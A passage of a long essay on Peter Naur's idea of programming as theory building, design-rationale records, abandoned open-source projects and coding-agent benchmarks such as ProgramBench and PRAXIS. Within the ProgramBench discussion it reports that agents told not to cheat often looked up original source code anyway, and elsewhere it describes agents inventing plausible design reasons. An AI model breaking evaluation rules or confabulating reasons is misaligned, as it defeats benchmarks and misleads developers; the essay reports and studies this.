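If the main problem is that nobody records the reasons, recording them should help. Researchers have tried this since 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems. Participants in a design discussion record each issue, the possible positions on it and the arguments for and against each position. For the clinics' booking program, the issue might be what to do with a cancelled appointment, and the positions would be to delete it or keep it and mark it as cancelled. Later design-rationale systems turned such notes into linked diagrams or used similar categories, such as questions, options and criteria.

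These systems are a lot of work to use. Designers must stop to classify their arguments while they are still having them, and the benefit mostly goes to other people, years later. This is probably a large part of why few software teams adopted them.

There is some evidence that recording the reasons for a design helps readers. Laurent Karsenty, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents* (1996), asked designers to assess a design made by other people. About half of their questions were about the reasons for the design, and they found answers to 41% of those in the recorded rationale. The rationale's writers had not foreseen the other questions, or had not thought the answers worth recording.

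Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell came closer to the experiment needed to test Naur's compiler story. In *Is a Design Rationale Vital when Predicting Change Impact?* (2000), they asked 17 people from industry and universities to analyse realistic changes to two complex embedded systems. Only some had a document explaining the reasons for the architecture. For one system, people with the document were significantly faster and more accurate, but the results for the other were inconclusive. The experiment was small, but it is evidence that a written explanation can give newcomers some of what they need to plan a change.

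In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that nobody designs software by reasoning in order from requirements to code, because people learn about the requirements as they go and make mistakes that they have to undo. They still wanted designers to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced, much as mathematicians publish a tidy proof without the wrong turns. These documents include the requirements, a guide to the program's modules and a precise description of each module's interface. Parnas and Clements also wanted designers to record the alternatives they rejected, and why, so that a maintainer who has the same idea years later can find out what was wrong with it.

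Parnas and Clements' method requires a lot of writing, which the team must revise whenever the design changes. Parnas and Clements supported the method with argument and their own experience, but did not compare teams that used it with teams that didn't.

The cheapest of these proposals is also the one many teams actually use. In a blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), the developer Michael Nygard suggested writing a page or two about each important decision and storing it with the code. He was worried about the newcomer who meets a puzzling decision and can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. For the booking program, a record could look like this:

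```
# 7. Keep cancelled appointments

Status: accepted

Context: The clinics charge for late cancellations.
Patients dispute these charges months later, and staff
then need to see the original booking.

Decision: We will never delete rows from `appointments`.
We will set `status` to `cancelled` instead.

Consequences: Every search for free time must ignore
cancelled rows. The table will keep growing.
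```

If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, so nobody has to keep a long document consistent. Nygard's evidence was modest. His company had used the format for a few months, and the six to ten developers who had rotated through the projects said they appreciated the context the records gave them.

Researchers disagree somewhat about when to write such records. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, advises teams to record their intentions when they make a decision, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible. That seems right for rejected alternatives, which leave no trace in the code. However, the rationale in Bratthall's experiment was written after the fact and still helped with one of the systems. Ko and colleagues suggest recording design knowledge when somebody asks for it, because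 nobody may ever read the rest. This also partly answers Naur's objection that the writer of a document has to guess what readers will ask.

Barn and Clark go much further, proposing that teams express the theory itself as sets of statements about the program and its domain. One could then use these statements to work out whether any other claim about the program is true. They leave the tools for doing this to future research.

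### Projects that outlived their developers

Open-source projects provide the best evidence against Naur's strict claim. Their code and its history are public, often along with much of the discussion about the code, and strangers sometimes take over the projects.

To find such projects, researchers use the truck factor, the number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before a project was in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimates it from the record of changes. The algorithm identifies each file's main authors and looks for the smallest group who are main authors of at least half the files. A project counts as having lost its core developers when everyone in this group has stopped contributing for at least a year, and as having survived if somebody new later contributes enough to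 join the group. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeats the study on a much larger set of projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Selection | From the 500 most popular on GitHub in each of six languages | At least 20 stars and 10 contributors on GitHub |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
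| Survivors among these | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |

Less popular projects are presumably easier to abandon, which may explain some of the gap between 16% and 90%, but the studies also seem to define the loss of developers differently. Avelino and colleagues count developers as gone only if someone else was still contributing a year after them, so they don't count it as a loss when everyone stops at once. The studies also found opposite relationships between age and survival, with survivors younger than the other projects in the smaller study and older in the larger one.

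All such counts warrant some caution. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three influential studies of software repositories using four data-extraction tools. Two of the three overall conclusions held with every tool, but the third could change depending on the tool.

Who rescued the projects matters most for Naur's claim. Avelino and colleagues define a newcomer as someone who first contributed after the core developers had left. In 41% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers were newcomers, and in another 7% some of them were. So newcomers alone took over about 50 projects, or roughly one in six of those that had lost their core developers. Usually one person was enough. In composer/satis, for example, the two core developers made their last contributions in August and December 2015, and by January 2017 a new developer had done enough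 work to count as core.

The researchers also surveyed the people who had taken over surviving projects, and 33 replied. The barriers they mentioned most often were a lack of time (seven people) and trouble getting permission to change the main repository (five). Three mentioned a lack of experience. The reported barriers don't include missing documentation or code that they couldn't understand. But the survey left out people who tried to understand a program and gave up.

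Two other answers make these takeovers less of a challenge to Naur. Twelve people said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them, so at least some did not learn alone. Seventeen had started contributing because they already used the software, so they knew from experience what it was for and where it fell short. That knowledge is part of the theory in Naur's sense, and they had not needed the original team to teach it to them.

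The measure also doesn't separate people who understood a program from people who replaced most of it. A newcomer who threw away half the files and wrote new ones would count as a rescuer. Naur recommended doing more or less that with a dead program, so some of these programs may have survived because newcomers did what he advised.

With the computer game *Doom*, people clearly kept the old program. Its publisher, id Software, released most of the source code in 1997, and programmers who had not worked on the game have adapted and extended it ever since. They had some notes from its lead programmer and a large community of players who knew exactly how the game should behave. They could also replay recorded games, which go visibly wrong if a change alters the rules of movement or combat even slightly. Few business programs have such a good way to check whether a newcomer has understood them.

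### Costly, but possible

Naur's defenders could say that newcomers to an open-source project do, in a sense, learn from the original team through its old emails and discussions. But an archived discussion is text, and the people who wrote it cannot correct a reader's mistakes. If a newcomer can build a working theory from the code, its history and an archive, then artifacts were enough, even if nobody wrote them as documentation. Barn and Clark take Naur to mean that reviving a program requires its original programmers to be present. On that reading, a single takeover by someone who never dealt with them is a counterexample, and there are very probably several among some 50 projects.

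Naur could reply that survival is a low standard. The compiler in his first case also survived, but its design deteriorated over about ten years. Neither study of abandoned projects examined whether the newcomers' changes fitted the existing design or were patched onto it, so the studies don't refute this objection.

The weaker version of Naur's claim, that revival is costly at best, has held up well. Developers find it hard to recover the reasons behind other people's code, even when they have the code and its author works nearby. Most projects that lose their core developers never find new ones, although in many of these cases lack of interest may be as good an explanation as lack of understanding. Much of what people were missing was unrecorded knowledge, such as the reason for a decision, which a colleague could explain when asked. This evidence therefore supports Naur's warning about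 relying on the documents that teams actually write, but gives little support to his belief that better documents could not have helped.

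## Can a coding agent form a theory of a program from text?

People sometimes rebuild a working theory of a program from its artifacts, and it helps if they have used the software first. A coding agent can read the same artifacts, and much faster. Three writers start from Naur's essay but reach different conclusions about agents, partly because they look at different things: the model's weights, a single session, or the files that remain after it ends.

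### Only the programmer can carry it

*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) notes that a model's weights stay the same throughout a session. If Naur is right that the theory of a program exists mainly in somebody's head, the model cannot learn it, and the programmer remains wholly responsible for building and retaining it.

Burke presents this as a consequence of Naur's view and also describes a rival view. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wanted people to write programs as essays that combine code and explanation, an approach he called literate programming. It assumes that good prose can convey the theory of a program. The environment Burke built mostly follows Knuth. It keeps prose, code and tests in one file and tracks the names that connect them, so an agent that opens the code also gets the explanation. Burke leaves the question of whether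 agents do better with it to future work.

His premise about the weights is correct, but it doesn't rule out learning within a session. By the fiftieth step, the model's input contains files, error messages and its own earlier conclusions, so its next reply will differ from what the same weights would have produced at the start. Whether what has accumulated in the conversation amounts to a theory depends on what the agent can then do.

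### A theory for the length of a session

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke agrees with Naur that the theory is the main product of programming. He thinks agents can build one because they make changes that work, which should require a theory if it does for people. He adds that their logs show them proposing a hypothesis about how a system works, testing it, and adjusting it. He often races agents to find the cause of a fault and sometimes loses, and he refuses to believe that anything can debug a million-line program without building a theory of it.

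He is cautious about the first reason. An agent might be matching the program to theories of similar programs in its training data, or it might build "local theories" that are good enough as long as too many of them don't accumulate. In the clinics' booking program, a local theory might cover how a hold expires and which functions depend on it, but not disputed charges. He considers it an open question whether agents can build working theories of every codebase.

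Goedecke is confident that agents cannot retain a theory and so have to construct it from scratch every time. He thinks the next big improvement may be a way around this, such as letting agents modify their own weights or giving them contexts long enough for weeks of work.

How much this loss matters depends on how much work it takes to start again. Naur warned that revival is laborious for humans, whereas Goedecke estimates that an agent builds its theory in minutes. An agent could build a new theory for each task if a few minutes were enough for an adequate one, but in that time it leaves most of a large program unopened. Separate sessions can also interpret the same files differently. One might treat a vaccination morning as a long hold and the next as a clinic closure, and each would write code accordingly.

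An agent can also lose track of something well before the session ends. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to rebuild gomplate, a tool for filling in text templates, from its documentation and a copy it could run. On its fourth turn, or exchange with its tools, the agent obtained a list of all of gomplate's function groups. It never mentioned six of them again in the remaining 25 turns and left them out of the finished program, which caused 126 tests to fail.

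In another attempt, a smaller model read a function's correct definition near the start, wrote it incorrectly about fifty turns later and kept the mistake through five rewrites. Chen and colleagues blame long conversations, and software that shortens them by summarising or removing earlier text. The agents had found the relevant facts but did not use them when needed, which also fits Ryle's distinction between knowledge in a museum and knowledge in a workshop.

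### The theory outside any mind

*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) starts from the same forgetfulness but reverses Naur's conclusion. Monperrus argues that because agents keep nothing in mind between sessions, the theory of a program must be kept outside their minds, mainly in the code.

He uses "knowledge as code" to mean knowledge written in a programming language or a machine-readable data format that somebody can validate by running it. He compares code with speech, writing and the weights of language models on thirteen properties, including whether the knowledge survives when nobody has it in mind, whether two competent readers recover the same content and whether a machine can check it. He judges that only code has all thirteen. A sentence in a manual can become false without anyone noticing, but a test that no longer matches the world fails the next time it runs.

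Monperrus also describes how agents learn things they did not get from any document. One agent, while automating the messaging application Telegram, ran a short program to create a channel. After seeing the response, the agent wrote code to extract the new channel's identifier from responses of that form. To measure how common this is, Monperrus examined 24,957 edits from his own agents' sessions. He counted an edit as learned by execution if it contained a distinctive name or number that had first appeared in the output of something the agent ran.

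By this measure, agents had learned 11.6% of the edits by execution, and these contained 27.9% of the edited lines. When he matched sessions with the output of unrelated ones, the share was 0.12%, so chance explains very little of the result. The sessions all came from one researcher, who worked mostly on prototypes. Still, they show that an agent, like a newcomer, can learn about a program by running it as well as by reading.

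The argument that the theory must be in the code is weaker than this evidence. If agents forget everything, whatever lasts must be stored outside them, but it doesn't follow that the theory lasts. Some of it might disappear at the end of each session.

Monperrus also says that code is the first medium in which people can write down Ryle's knowing how and have a machine carry it out. That is true of the task the program performs, since the booking code contains a procedure for holding an appointment and the computer follows it. But Naur was concerned with the ability to change the booking code well, and running the code does not exercise that ability.

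Reasons are a further difficulty, and Monperrus concedes it. Goals, values and the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed, so they have to go into comments and names, which no execution checks. For the telephone holds, the result could look like this:

```python
# Patients look for their diary while on the phone.
HOLD_MINUTES = 10

def test_hold_expires():
    hold = reserve(slot, start="09:00")
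    assert hold.is_active(at="09:09")
    assert not hold.is_active(at="09:11")
```

The test fails if somebody changes the ten minutes to five, but it still passes if the clinics move to online booking and nobody telephones any more, even though the comment is then out of date. Knowledge as code therefore records the reasons behind a program only as prose stored next to the code, a kind of record Naur distrusted.

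Even the part that machines can check often has no tests. Monperrus found 41 repositories that agents had written entirely, and 33 of them had no test suite.

### Faces, rules and weights

Naur wrote as though only people could have a theory. In 1985 most programs did only what somebody had spelled out, so it was easy to conclude from his premise about criteria that a computer could never recognise a resemblance.

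Naur gave faces as one example of something people recognise by similarity without being able to state the criteria, and machines now recognise faces too. A typical system uses a neural network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers. During training on photographs of many people, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The engineers never state what makes two faces alike, and they could not read it off the weights afterwards. So even if Naur is right that nobody can state the criteria, it doesn't follow that only a human mind can recognise similarities without them.

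Naur has given no reason why an agent could not have a theory, whether or not the weights count as rules. His defenders might say that they do, since they are a finite list of numbers that a person with enough time could apply by hand. But then rules for recognising faces exist, and Naur's premise is false. If the weights aren't rules, because no reader could understand them as a description of a face, the premise stands, but machines can also recognise faces without rules.

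Face recognition also bears on Burke's argument about fixed weights. A system can usually learn to recognise someone who was not in its training data without changing its weights. It stores the list of numbers for a few photographs of that person and compares later photographs with it. A coding agent may do something comparable when it reads an unfamiliar program and keeps its findings in the conversation.

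The comparison with face recognition only shows that this is possible. People who train face-recognition systems have a vast number of photographs and a definite answer to whether any two show the same person. There is no comparable collection for software that matches new demands to the parts of the existing design they resemble, and experienced programmers may disagree about which part a demand resembles.

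None of this makes documents better at conveying a theory. The face-recognition network learned to recognize faces in training and could not have learned this from a written description of faces. The stored numbers for a new person are useful only to a system that already has the right weights. Similarly, if an agent reads the rule about "new ways of reserving time" and sees that it covers a vaccination morning, its ability to see this came mostly from training, and the rule supplied a hint. A better model may get more out of the same instruction file.

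### Doing and explaining

Ryle described having a theory in terms of what a person can do, so his tests can apply to an agent whether or not it has a mind. Goedecke similarly doesn't much care whether a model has a "real" theory or a synthetic equivalent if he can watch it test hypotheses and answer questions correctly, though he has some sympathy for the view that only human minds can have theories.

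Agents can make changes that work, but it is harder to say how good those changes are. Goedecke gives some figures for his own work. He starts two or three agents at once and compares what each produces with his mental model of the system. About 80% of the time the output doesn't fit, and he stops the agent or tells it what it missed. He reviews the rest carefully and uses about half of it, or roughly a tenth of everything the agents produce.

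Group A reviewed group B's compiler proposals in much the same way. The figures are one engineer's estimates, and he doesn't say how many of the rejected changes would have worked. If most would have, his experience fits Naur's account of patches that work but spoil a design, but if most were faulty, it only shows that agents make mistakes.

Agents are probably best at explaining the code. An agent can answer a question such as "What happens when a hold expires?" by reading the code or running the program, and anyone who doubts the answer can check it the same way. An agent that looks up each answer when asked will therefore often pass this test.

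Naur's compiler case also shows the limits of answering questions. Group B could have asked about any of the facilities they overlooked, but they didn't know they needed to. An agent that answers questions well is most useful to somebody who already has enough of the theory to ask the right ones. An agent working alone has to think of the questions itself, and the agent that rebuilt gomplate never returned to the six groups of functions it had seen.

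### Whose reason is it?

Code usually shows what a design does, but not the reasons that justify it. If a developer asks an agent why the booking program never deletes appointments, the agent might reply that this preserves a history of changes for auditors, or that other tables refer to the appointments. Both are common reasons for keeping old rows in a database and are compatible with the code, but the team's actual reason was the disputed late-cancellation charges.

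A plausible invention like this can be hard to detect because the program behaves the same whatever the reason was, so no test will reveal the mistake. But the reason matters when circumstances change. If the clinics stop charging for late cancellations, the team will know that their reason no longer applies and can reconsider the rule, while somebody who believes the story about auditors will keep the rule.

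A reason for a design choice is easier to trust if the agent can cite where it found it, such as a decision record or a commit message. Without a source, the agent is inferring what the designer could have meant from what designers generally mean. People do this too, but a human designer can sometimes remember the original reason. An agent that designed the code in an earlier session has only the reasons that somebody saved, and must infer the rest from the code as it would with a stranger's.

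An experiment could measure how often agents invent reasons. Researchers could take projects with good decision records, hide the records, ask agents for the reasons behind the decisions and compare the answers with the records. They could also ask programmers who are new to the projects, since some reasons are easy to guess. Goedecke's observation that agents answer questions correctly doesn't settle how often they invent reasons, because he doesn't separate questions about what the code does from questions about why it was written that way.

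### Answering a new demand

Naur cared most about how a programmer responds when asked to make a program do something new. An agent might do well at this because it has seen many other programs. Many booking systems let staff block out time, so an agent may connect the vaccination morning with that feature. It is harder to see that this program's telephone hold already does nearly the same job.

Goedecke's experience suggests that the kind of program matters. He finds that agents work well on fairly ordinary applications that are well represented in the training data, such as programs that mainly store and retrieve records. He finds it plausible that they would struggle with a truly strange one. This is consistent with agents borrowing theories from similar programs, but one would expect the same of an experienced human contractor. A better test would be a program that looks ordinary but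 departs from the usual design for a good reason, because an agent relying on a borrowed theory would then make the wrong change.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Some benchmarks come close to what Naur called revival. The agent has to recreate a program without seeing the original code, and hidden tests or requirements show how well the copy behaves.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The researchers compiled each program into a binary, a file the computer can run but the agent cannot read. The agent receives the binary and instructions for using the program, and it can run any command and see the output. It then writes its own version of the program, choosing the programming language and design. The researchers run the same commands on both versions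 and compare the results. There are 248,853 of these tests, about 770 for a typical program.

In the original study, published in May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test for even one program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Chen and colleagues later reported that even the strongest models, such as GPT-5.5, fully rebuilt fewer than 1%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

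Chen and colleagues also improved the scores by dividing the work between two agents. One explores the binary and describes its behaviour in a specification, under headings such as flags, output format and edge cases. The other gets the specification, the documentation and the binary, but not the first agent's reasoning, and writes the program. Across four models, this raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3%. Part of the gain may come from the extra work of a second agent. Still, the first agent used a document to pass on what it had learned, so at least knowledge of what a program does can outlast a session. The specification had no heading for why the program behaves as it does.

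*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent even less to read. The agent sees an application only on a screen, as a person would, and operates it by pointer and keyboard. It decides when to stop exploring and must then build a working replica. The benchmark covers 54 websites and Android applications, with 1,446 hidden requirements such as creating an item, editing it and finding it again after a restart. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, tests each requirement on the replica and gives full credit if it works, half if it partly works, a quarter for a placeholder and nothing if it is broken.

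The best of five systems, Kimi K3 running in Kimi Code, earned an average credit, called the weighted fidelity score, of 0.530 and fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements. These results come from 42 of the 54 applications, with a single attempt at each. On the websites, agents did best at reproducing browsing and navigation, with an average credit of 0.487, and worst at automation and repeated events, with 0.058. This is roughly what one would expect if rules that operate behind the screen are hard to infer from the screen, although only two applications had requirements for automation and repeated events.

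The two benchmarks allow agents to consult different things:

| | ProgramBench | SWE-Recreation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Instructions for using the program | None |
| The running program | Yes, by entering commands | Yes, by screen, pointer and keyboard |
| Original source code | No | No |
| Internet access while building | No, in the main experiment | Allowed |
| Other material | Files for testing, such as images | A starting template and invented content |
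| Possible knowledge from training | The original source code | The same or similar applications |

Training is the hardest of these to control. Under the rules in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent on ProgramBench must work only from what it observes, even if it recognises the program. This instruction can discourage the agent from looking up the source code, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training from its weights.

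Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different programming language from the original program's, to limit their use of remembered code. Two Claude models did noticeably worse, the three GPT models did slightly better and the others changed little, so it is unclear how much the agents relied on memory. In another experiment, they allowed internet access but forbade cheating. For three of the four models, a panel of judge models flagged between 20% and 36% of attempts as cheating, mostly for looking up the source code.

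A port, which translates a program into another language, is a much easier kind of rebuilding. When Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, moved from the language Zig to Rust in July 2026, the old source code was available. A port can carry over the original's structure function by function, including parts whose purpose nobody involved understands. If the original developers are still working on the program, they can also answer questions. A successful port is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have recovered the theory from documents.

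### Why a good copy is not enough

Even a perfect score on ProgramBench would not refute Naur, because the benchmark deliberately ignores differences in design between programs that behave alike. Yang and colleagues found that the models tended to put all their code in one file and wrote longer functions than the human programmers had. Such code might work well and still be hard to extend.

A faithful copy also reproduces mistakes. If the booking program wrongly releases held appointments at midnight, an agent that observes this will copy it, and the copy will pass a hidden test taken from the original. Someone who has the theory would recognise the fault because they know what the holds are for. In SWE-Recreation, people and a model wrote the requirements in terms of what users can do, which comes closer to the program's purpose, but the judge still sees only what happens on the screen.

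Low scores are equally poor evidence that an agent has no theory. To pass every test on ProgramBench, an agent must reproduce exact output and error messages for inputs it has to guess. Gomplate's developers probably couldn't do that from memory, though they would know how to add a function to it. Xu and colleagues try to separate failing to discover a behaviour from failing to build it. According to a judge that looked at sampled screenshots, the best system visibly reached only 37.7% of the requirements while exploring. Its average credit on those was 0.598, so it often failed to reproduce even behaviour it had come across.

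A better test of revival would continue after the rebuilding. Researchers could ask the agent to make changes that the original program's users requested later, without telling it how the developers had responded. They could then measure how much work each change took and ask the developers whether the change fitted the design. The agent's changes might differ from the developers' and still be good, as long as they did not make the next change harder.

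## What does an agent miss after reading the whole repository?

Even when a coding agent can open every file in a repository, it makes mistakes that the program's own developers would not. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what such an agent lacks, and then built a system to supply it.

The main benchmark was KoCo-Bench, which takes programming tasks from 25 real projects in specialised fields such as reinforcement learning and model optimisation. The agent gets the project's repository and a description of a function, and has to write the function. It solves a task only if its code passes every test. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved 19.1% of the tasks using the model DeepSeek-V3.2.

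To check whether the agent had just failed to find the relevant code, the researchers gave it the source of everything that the correct function depends on. This raised the success rate by 19.9% in relative terms, to about 22.9%. They then had the agent explore the repository and summarise the domain knowledge behind those dependencies, and supplied the summaries along with the source. The summaries improved the success rate by only 4.8% in relative terms, or about one percentage point.

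The agent still failed about three quarters of the tasks. Some of these failures may only reflect the model's limits as a programmer, which the experiment didn't measure separately. But Jiang and colleagues went through failures by hand and concluded that the main cause was a lack of what they call tacit knowledge, meaning the business rules, conventions and agreements about how parts of a program work together that developers learn on the job and rarely write down.

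### A method that ran and passed no test

One of the failed tasks was to write a factory method, a function that assembles an object and returns it ready for use. The object was an engine for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. To find the passages, the engine converts each piece of stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then looks for embeddings close to the question's.

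The agent had its own summaries and the source of every dependency. It followed the patterns in that source, and the method it wrote ran without error and returned an engine. But the method passed none of the tests because it broke two unwritten contracts.

The first contract is that stored text must go into the same template as users' questions before the agent embeds it. The template is a fixed wording placed around the text, and code elsewhere in the project applies it to each question. The agent embedded the stored text without the template, so the two sets of embeddings are mismatched and retrieval gets worse without an error message.

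The second concerns a callback, a function the engine uses to call a language model. The agent passed the callback directly to the engine, which was all the engine needed. But other stages of the project, such as the one that splits a complicated question into simpler ones, get their model from a shared router, so the factory method should have registered the callback there too. Without that registration, those stages silently fall back on a default model and produce incorrect results.

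The agent's record contains no search for either contract and no sign that the agent suspected anything was missing. A search tool helps only someone who has a question, and the agent had none, because it had called each function as its interface prescribed and nothing had crashed. Group B was in much the same position with Naur's compiler.

The code that handles questions applies the template, and the later stages read from the router, so somebody who traced the data from the factory method to everything that eventually uses it could have worked out both contracts. Jiang and colleagues describe tacit knowledge as existing only in developers' minds, which overstates the case for this example. But nobody had written in the repository that the two places must agree, and the agent had no reason to compare them.

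### Practising on code that already works

PRAXIS, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, lets an agent make its mistakes in advance, on functions for which the project already has a correct version. It works like this:

1. An analysis program draws a dependency graph, which records which functions call each other and which use data that others produce.
2. PRAXIS picks functions to practise on. It prefers those that contain rules specific to the project, those that many others call and those that call many others.
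3. A language model writes a description of each chosen function and a set of test inputs. PRAXIS removes the body of the function, and the agent writes it again from the description.
4. PRAXIS runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its version. If it still fails, it gets to see the original.
5. The agent writes down what it got wrong as knowledge units. A unit states when a rule applies, what the rule is and which difference revealed it, and a model adds a confidence score between 0 and 1.
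6. PRAXIS attaches each unit to its function in the graph. It also copies the unit to connected functions, up to four steps away, if a model judges it relevant there.
7. When the agent later searches, reads or edits code during a real task, PRAXIS adds the units for that code to the tool's output.

The last step deals with the problem of the missing question, because the agent receives the rule without looking for it. The researchers excluded the functions in the benchmark's tasks from the practice, so the agent could not memorise the answers.

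In the clinics' booking program, the agent might practise on the function that searches for free time. Its own version would probably treat every row in `appointments` as taken. For a morning with a cancelled appointment at 10:30, the original function offers 10:30 to the next patient and the agent's version doesn't. The resulting unit could look like this:

```
When:        writing any search for free time
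Rule:        ignore appointments whose status is `cancelled`
Evidence:    find_free_times offers 10:30, the new version does not
Confidence:  0.85
```

If practice on different functions produces the same rule, PRAXIS merges the units into one with a higher confidence score. For units with scores c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the merged score is 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ). Two units at 0.6 become one at 0.84, which is above the 0.7 minimum for PRAXIS to show a unit to the agent.

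The formula is correct for independent pieces of evidence, but a model that misunderstands a project may well make the same mistake twice, and the merged score will then be too high. Still, when two engineers rated a random sample of 75 units, the confidence scores agreed fairly well with their ratings (a rank correlation of 0.75). The engineers gave the units an average of 4.28 for truthfulness on a five-point scale.

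### How much did the practice add?

With PRAXIS, OpenHands solved 32.06% of the tasks. The best of the other systems, OpenCollab, a framework in which several agents work together, solved 27.48%. If the benchmark has 131 tasks, as these percentages suggest, OpenHands solved 42 with PRAXIS and 25 on its own, and OpenCollab solved 36. A lead of six tasks is not large. Jiang and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over the other systems in the average share of tests passed per task, but not in the share of tasks solved.

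To see what the practice contributed, the researchers ran a version of PRAXIS that was identical except that it extracted its units by reading the source code. It also solved 27.48%. They take this to confirm that nobody can recover tacit knowledge by analysing the source directly.

That conclusion seems too strong. Units that came only from reading raised OpenHands from 25 tasks to 36, and practice then raised it to 42. So reading recovered a good deal, provided the agent got the right note at the right moment. The summaries in the preliminary experiment may have helped so little because the agent got them all at the start.

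The other parts of PRAXIS mattered about as much as practice did. The agent solved four or five fewer tasks when any one of them was removed, compared with six fewer without practice. The average share of tests passed fell further without the graph (from 56.01% to 48.80%) than without practice (to 51.17%). Practice helped, but there is only weak evidence that nothing could replace it.

Notes from experience don't always help, either. SWE-Exp, an earlier method that collects lessons from an agent's past work and retrieves them for new tasks, solved only 7.83% of tasks with the same model and agent framework, far fewer than OpenHands solved without notes. Jiang and colleagues blame lessons that were too general and were not checked for quality.

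How much PRAXIS helps depends heavily on the model:

| Agent | Model | Solved without PRAXIS | Solved with PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 16.03% | 42.75% |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.08% | 32.06% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3.6-Plus | 25.95% | 27.48% |
| SWE-Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.96% | 35.12% |

GPT-5.5 gained about 35 tasks and Qwen3.6-Plus about two. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model gains most if it is strong in general but saw little of these specialised fields in training. They don't test this explanation, and GPT-5.5 oddly started out below both of the other models. OpenHands may have suited it badly. Missing project knowledge can't fully explain Qwen3.6-Plus's failures, because it used the same method and still failed nearly three quarters of the tasks.

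PRAXIS also helped, though less, on a different kind of task. In AInsteinBench, agents fix faults in scientific software such as the chemistry package PySCF. With PRAXIS, OpenHands fixed 31.2% of the faults, up from 27.2%. Most of the improvement was on the harder faults.

### An apprenticeship without a master

PRAXIS passed only text from practice to the real tasks, and a few lines were often enough. Jiang and colleagues inspected 50 tasks and found that the agent used the units in 82% of them, usually to good effect. In this report's terms, most of what they call tacit knowledge was unrecorded rather than inexpressible.

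How the agent got the knowledge does seem to matter. Naur thought that newcomers learn a program's theory by working on it while someone who has the theory corrects them. PRAXIS reproduces part of this. The agent attempts a real task, finds out that it was wrong and tries again, but the correction comes from the existing code, so no person needs to be present. That should help anyone who has to revive a program after its team has gone.

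A human supervisor can also explain why an output is right, while the original function shows only which output is right for a given input. The kinds of knowledge that the two engineers found among the 75 units reflect this limit, since none of the categories is for reasons. About 35% of the units were business rules, 24% were patterns for using the project's functions, 23% were contracts between parts of the program and 15% were conventions for handling errors. The remaining few were matters of style.

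Practice also turns any mistake in the existing code into a rule, which PRAXIS then shows to later sessions.

More importantly for Naur's argument, a correct version exists only for things the program already does. When the clinics first ask for vaccination mornings, there is nothing to compare the agent's attempt with. The benchmark has the same limitation, because its tasks are to write functions that the project's developers had already written and the researchers had hidden. It therefore measures how well an agent can fill a gap in a finished design, which is easier than deciding how to extend the design.

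Tests were also the only measure of whether the agent had solved a task. A function may pass every test and still be the sort of patch that group A would have rejected, or it may fail because it follows a reasonable design that the tests didn't allow for. Nobody asked the projects' developers which of the 42 solutions they would have accepted.

### What people who build agents report

People who build coding agents describe a similar gap. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed another 80. The interviewees said that the reasons for a design, old constraints and project conventions often stayed in developers' heads. One pointed out that a person can ask a developer why the code is the way it is, but "the model has no way to ask". Putting more of the repository into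 the model's input didn't help with this, and could bury the parts that mattered.

The interviewees are mostly from large technology companies and may describe their own products too favourably, so this complaint about something those products can't do is more believable.

Their teams had three main responses, which the survey respondents then rated:

- Some write down recurring pitfalls and conventions as skills, instructions that an agent can reuse. 83.8% of respondents considered this effective.
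- Some configure the agent to stop and ask when it lacks knowledge that it needs (83.5%).
- Some keep the input short and add information only as the task requires it (73.1%).

These are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether any of the three improved the agents' work.

Stopping to ask is the most direct substitute for the colleague in the next room, and a model's inability to ask comes partly from how people set it up. But asking works only if the agent notices that it lacks something. The agent that wrote the factory method would have had no reason to stop. Asking is more promising when the gap is easy to notice, for instance when two rules in the repository contradict each other.

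One interviewee said that an exceptional senior developer differs from a strong graduate largely in taste, which means knowing where to make a change and what kind of change would be a good one. The interviewee didn't know how to define taste, or how to measure it so that agents could improve at it. Naur makes a similar claim, that only people with the theory can tell an extension of the design from a patch. Taste is also the study's best candidate for knowledge that nobody could write down, although one person's failure to define it is weak evidence that a definition is impossible.

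### Developers who know their own repositories

If undocumented knowledge matters, AI tools should help least when the person using them already has a lot of it. An experiment from early 2025 seemed to support this, though the tools have changed so much since then that its main result is out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

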